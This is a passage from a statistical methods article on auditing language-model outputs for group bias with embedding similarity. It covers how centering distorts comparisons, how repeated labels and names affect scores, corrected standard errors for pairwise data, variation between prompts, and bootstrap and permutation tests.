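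The following numbers show how this can happen. Group A supplies two thirds of the texts and has a mean similarity of 0.75, while group B supplies one third and has 0.51. Because most texts are about group A, the overall average lies closer to that group. After centering, each text in group A consists of a part shared by the whole group, with length 0.1, and an individual part at a right angle to it, with length 0.5. In group B the lengths are 0.2 and 0.7. Once we rescale, the mean similarity is roughly the squared shared part divided by the squared total length:

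$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.04 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.7^2} = 0.08$$

Group B now looks more uniform than group A, although its texts are still spread much more widely. This is because rescaling stretched group A's short leftover vectors to full length, which magnified the small differences between its texts.

An audit of race could easily meet these conditions. In the ChatGPT audit, three quarters of the texts are about minorities. If those texts resemble one another across groups, the overall average lies close to them, and centering with rescaling could hide or reverse the gap. Subtracting the average without rescaling does no harm, and the auditor can then compare each text's squared distance from its group's average, which centering doesn't change.

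### Repeated labels and names

Generated texts often repeat words from the prompt. For example, 14 of the 20 stories about a White American man that Lee and colleagues print contain the phrase "white American man". Two texts that share such a label may get a higher similarity score for that reason alone, and groups can differ in how often the label appears. If it appears in 70% of one group's texts and 90% of another's, both texts contain it in 49% of pairs from the first group and 81% of pairs from the second.

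Lee and colleagues reran the BERT analysis after deleting all words that signal race or gender, along with punctuation and capital letters. The similarity gaps relative to White Americans hardly changed, at 0.34 for African Americans, 0.28 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Repeated labels therefore explain almost none of the racial gap. The result also makes it less likely that the encoder was reacting only to the words "African American", though it could still have reacted to other clues, such as the name of a dish or a mention of heritage.

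Deleting the gender words roughly doubled the gender gap, from 0.037 to 0.073. Texts about White women also became more alike than texts about White men, although the original analysis had found no difference between them. The gender words had apparently made the measured gap smaller, which is another reason to treat the small gender effects in this audit with caution.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) found in *What is in a name?* that names of people, places and organizations can also make embeddings similar when the texts have nothing else in common, or dissimilar when their content matches. Removing the names before encoding improved results on two practical tasks.

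In an audit, though, names are partly a finding. The prompt supplies the label "Hispanic American woman", but the name Maria comes from the model. If most of the model's stories about her use that name, the portrayal is narrow, and deleting the names would hide this. It is better to report the gap both with and without names, and to count how often the most common name occurs in each group's texts.

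### Checks for an auditor

Most of these checks reuse texts that the auditor already has.

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis with encoders from different families, and give the average score of random pairs for each | A quirk of one encoder |
| Swap the group labels in the same texts and encode them again | An encoder that reacts to the label itself |
| Compare texts within length bands, and run a placebo that swaps each text for a random one of equal length from any group | Differences in length |
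| Delete group words, and then names as well | Repeated labels and names |
| Have people rate how alike pairs of texts are, with group words removed | A bias that all the encoders share |

The length placebo only reshuffles embeddings the auditor has already computed, so it needs no new encoding. The replacement texts should come from prompts with the same format and topic, because otherwise the placebo will reflect more than differences in length.

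Human ratings cost the most, but a few hundred pairs may be enough to show whether readers notice the gap that the encoder measures. Raters should judge plot and wording separately. A gap in wording alone would suggest that the model repeats stock phrases about a group, while a gap in plot would mean that it reuses the same storyline.

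## Statistical uncertainty when texts are compared in pairs

A gap that passes all these checks could still be due to chance or to the particular prompts the auditor chose. A standard error estimates how far a result would typically move if someone repeated the study with new data. Similarity audits tend to report tiny standard errors, which make chance look unlikely. In the ChatGPT audit, the gap of 0.33 between African and White Americans has a standard error of only 0.00065. This is far too small, because Lee and colleagues used a model that treats 13 million pairs of texts as 13 million separate pieces of evidence.

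### Pairs that share a text

The 500 texts from one prompt form 124,750 pairs, and each text belongs to 499 of them. If ChatGPT writes one odd story, all 499 of that story's similarity scores fall. Social scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries, since trade between France and Germany and trade between France and Italy both depend on France. *Dyadic Regression* (2019) notes that ignoring this overlap typically makes standard errors too small and produces too many false positives.

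For $n$ independent texts, the variance of the mean pairwise similarity is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\left[2(n-2)z_1 + z_2\right]$$

where $z_2$ is the variance of a single pair's similarity and $z_1$ is the covariance of two pairs that share one text. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) gives an equivalent formula, and *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (2016) traces the result to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding. The variance equals $z_2$ divided by the number of pairs, as the audits assume, only if $z_1$ is zero. But $z_1$ is large when some texts resemble most of the others and some resemble hardly any.

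Suppose a prompt has 100 texts and $z_1$ is a tenth of $z_2$. The bracket is then $(2 × 98 × 0.1 + 1)z_2 = 20.6z_2$, so the true standard error is $\sqrt{20.6} ≈ 4.5$ times the naive one. The 4,950 pairs give the same precision as about 240 independent pairs.

*On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means* (2022) splits the variance of a pair, $z_2$, into $2z_1$ and a remainder that can't be negative, so $z_1$ is at most half of $z_2$. In the worst case, when $z_1$ equals half of $z_2$, the true standard error is $\sqrt{n-1}$ times the naive one, and the 4,950 pairs give an estimate only as precise as 50 pairs with no text in common. The table applies both corrections to the chef experiment, where a t-statistic above about 2 counts as significant.

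| Compared with White American chefs | Reported t | If $z_1$ is a tenth of $z_2$ | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 34.2 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Asian Americans | 26.2 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Hispanic Americans | 68.9 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

All three gaps remain statistically significant even in the worst case. The racial gaps do too, with t-statistics of at least 5 in the no-hardship texts and at least 12 in the main audit.

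Lee and colleagues don't report $z_1$, and a few odd texts can push it close to the limit, so the worst case is worth checking. If 2% of a group's texts are equally unlike everything else, and all the other pairs are equally similar, $z_1$ is 49% of $z_2$. The long tail of dissimilar pairs in ChatGPT's texts suggests that a few odd texts may have raised $z_1$ in a similar way.

Smaller effects are more likely to lose significance. Lee and colleagues report that ChatGPT's texts were more alike for women than for men among African Americans (z = 10.8) and Asian Americans (z = 14.5). With 500 texts per prompt and $z_1$ at a tenth of $z_2$, these statistics drop to about 1.1 and 1.4, so neither difference would be significant. The difference among Hispanic Americans would remain significant, with a statistic of about 13.

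In the six-model study, Lee and Jeon describe their error bars as negligibly small because of the large sample, but the 79,600 pairs come from only 800 stories per model. The same correction would reduce the t-statistics of the two reversed gaps, Chocolatine's for race and phi-4's for gender, from 11.3 and 8.7 to 1.8 and 1.4, while the other models' gaps would stay significant. The two reversals may therefore be noise. (The correction is probably somewhat harsh here, because all four groups share the same templates and some of the variation cancels out.)

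Counting pairs also distorts study planning. For their stories about pictures, Lee and Jeon calculated that they needed 1,245 similarity scores for each matched pair of faces. They collected 50 stories per face, which gives about 2,450 scores. If $z_1$ is a tenth of $z_2$, those scores provide about as much information as 230 independent ones.

### Small topic classes

The loss of precision matters most after an auditor sorts texts by topic, because some classes then contain very few texts. The next table gives the standard error of a group's mean similarity, in standard deviations of the pair scores.

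| Texts in the class | Pairs | Naive standard error | If $z_1$ is a tenth of $z_2$ | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.014 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

With 20 texts, a gap of 0.33 might be only one or two standard errors from zero. In the smaller of ChatGPT's two hardship topics, the roughly 4,000 White pairs come from only about 90 to 130 texts. The t-statistic of 19 for Asian Americans in that topic could fall to little more than 2.

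The auditor can estimate the correct standard error from the similarities already computed. Gijbels and Omelka (2012), in *Testing for homogeneity of multivariate dispersions using dissimilarity measures*, use a method called the jackknife, which measures how much the result depends on each observation. If $\bar{s}_i$ is the average similarity of text $i$ to every other text in its group, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{4(n-1)}{n(n-2)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar{s}_i - \bar{s})^2$$

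In a large group, the standard error is close to twice the standard deviation of the $\bar{s}_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For regressions on pairs, *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) provides a similar correction, whose accuracy depends on the number of texts, not the number of pairs.

Corrections of this kind don't usually invalidate all the findings in a literature. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) reanalysed six years of studies of country pairs from one journal and found that the standard errors were about half as large as they should have been. After correction, two thirds of the significant results remained significant.

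An auditor also doesn't need to compare every pair. According to *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026), methods that learn from pairs of $n$ texts can improve at the same rate with about $n$ randomly chosen pairs as with all of them. In the example with 500 texts, 5,000 random pairs would give a standard error about 12% larger than using all 124,750 pairs. The money saved is better spent on generating new texts, preferably from new prompts.

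### Variation between prompts

Even a correct standard error for the chef stories describes only how the results would vary if ChatGPT answered the same chef prompts again. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes the same point about language models that grade answers, where agreement between repeated runs generalizes only to the prompt and model used. Experimental psychologists call the mistake of generalizing further the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that many studies of prompting make a version of this mistake by treating one output as typical of its prompt.

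The main ChatGPT audit had 13 formats, but its statistical model used them in a limited way. In simplified form, the similarity of a pair about group $g$ in format $f$ is

$$s = \alpha + a_f + \delta_g + d_{gf} + \text{error}$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall baseline and $\delta_g$ is the group's average gap from White Americans. The random intercept $a_f$ lets biographies be more alike than horror stories for every group. The random slope $d_{gf}$ lets the gap itself be larger in biographies than in horror stories. Lee and colleagues included the intercepts and left out the slopes, because they didn't expect the gap to vary between formats.

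This choice affects the standard errors in the results table. The baseline similarity for White Americans has a standard error of 0.16, because a different set of 13 formats could change it a lot. The standard errors of the racial gaps are about 250 times smaller, because the model holds the gaps constant across formats.

If the gap varies between formats with standard deviation $\tau$, the standard error of the average gap is at least $\tau/\sqrt{13}$. With $\tau = 0.2$, that is 0.055, and the gap of 0.33 is still six standard errors from zero. The gap would lose significance only if $\tau$ exceeded about 0.55, and we would then expect it to reverse in roughly a quarter of formats. That seems unlikely for such a consistent result, but Lee and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the 13 separate gaps.

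Collecting more texts per prompt doesn't help with this problem and can make the tests more misleading. In simulations in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, tests for an interaction should have produced false positives 5% of the time. Models with only random intercepts produced them 6.9% of the time with 4 repetitions, 12.4% with 8 and 19.7% with 16. When the models included all the random slopes, the rate stayed between 4.6% and 6.2%.

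Lee and Jeon's study of pictures shows the effect within one data set. Their statistical model gives each fictional person a separate baseline but assumes that facial typicality has the same effect for every person. The gender test depends on the number of people because gender differs only between them, while the typicality test depends on the number of story pairs because typicality also differs within each person. As a result, the test statistics for typicality were at least 290 in all three models, while the lowest for gender was 7.3, even though the gender gap was far larger in two of the models.

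Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *DEPART* (2026), which compares language models across 54 languages, found that the effect of splitting words into more pieces varied by model and averaged close to zero. The ChatGPT audit could have found no gender gap among White Americans for the same reason, if women's texts were more alike in some formats and men's in others.

According to *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a model with every possible random slope can miss real effects or fail to produce a stable estimate. With few prompts, it is simpler to compute one gap per prompt and analyse those gaps directly.

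### Resampling whole texts and prompts

The bootstrap handles both kinds of uncertainty without a formula, by imitating the collection of new data:

1. Draw as many prompts as the audit has, at random and with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all. Keep the texts about all groups together for each prompt.
2. Within each drawn prompt, draw texts about each group in the same way.
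3. Recompute the gap between the groups.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) likewise resamples its eight experimental conditions as whole units. The first step isn't possible in the chef experiment, because it has only one scenario to draw from.

Drawing texts with replacement creates copies, which inflate similarity as reused texts do in matching. About one pair in $n$ is a text compared with its own copy. In a class of 20 texts, that would raise a mean of 0.30 to 0.335, which could create a false gap next to a larger class. The auditor can leave these pairs out with

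$$\bar{s}^{*} = \frac{\lVert \sum_i w_i x_i \rVert^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}{n^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $x_i$ is an embedding scaled to length 1 and $w_i$ is the number of times the draw includes text $i$. Liu and Shu use the version in which every $w_i$ is 1. The formula needs only sums of embeddings, so thousands of repetitions are cheap.

### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test estimates how large a gap would arise if the group labels made no difference. The auditor shuffles the labels among texts on the same topic and from the same prompt, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times. Each group keeps its share of each topic, so a difference in topics between the groups can't produce the result.

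Plain shuffling tests a stronger claim than the auditor wants to test. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that the test is exact only if the two groups' texts have the same distribution in every respect. Stories about Hispanic and White American chefs may be equally varied but fail this condition because their usual dishes differ. Gijbels and Omelka found that plain shuffling gives the wrong rate of false positives when the distance between groups is large relative to the spread within them.

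Gijbels and Omelka's remedy is to subtract each group's average from its members before shuffling. This works with distances that stay the same when a whole group is shifted, but cosine similarity changes under such a shift. For embeddings of length 1, however, mean cosine similarity equals one minus half the mean squared Euclidean distance, so the auditor can shuffle with squared distances and still test the same gap. An audit should subtract each group's average within each topic and prompt. Gijbels and Omelka worked with ecological data, such as the mix of coral species along a reef, and in their simulations the centred test's error rate stayed close to the intended rate when each group had more than 10 observations. PERMDISP, a routine described in PRIMER-e's *General description*, compares members' distances to their group's centre instead.

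Groups can still differ in other ways after centring, for instance if only one has a few extreme outliers. Dividing the gap by its standard error in every shuffle (studentizing) makes the test more reliable in large samples. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) warns that without this step an auditor may too often identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

The results of these shuffles apply only to the prompts in the audit. To test whether the gap holds across prompts, the auditor can compute one gap per prompt and flip the signs of the gaps at random. Thirteen prompts allow 8,192 combinations of signs, so if all 13 gaps have the same sign, the p-value is 2/8,192, or about 0.0002. The p-value is always 1 with a single prompt and can't go below 0.06 with five, so an audit needs at least six prompts to reach the usual 5% threshold.

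### A common scale for separate experiments

Estimating how much topic contributes to a gap requires comparing gaps from different sets of texts, each with its own error. Suppose the raw cosine gap is 0.010 with open prompts and 0.007 with fixed topics, each with a standard error of 0.002. Both gaps are clearly significant, but their difference of 0.003 has a standard error of √(0.002² + 0.002²), or about 0.0028, so topic could explain none of the original gap or most of it.

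This calculation requires both gaps to be on the same scale, but the gaps in the ChatGPT experiments were standardized separately. Liu and Shu also divide each measure by its own standard deviation, which is reasonable because they are comparing encoders on the same comments. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standardized effects can be artificially large because model output varies little, and prompts that fix the topic may reduce that variation further. The auditor should therefore bootstrap the difference between the two gaps in raw cosine units, using one encoder throughout.
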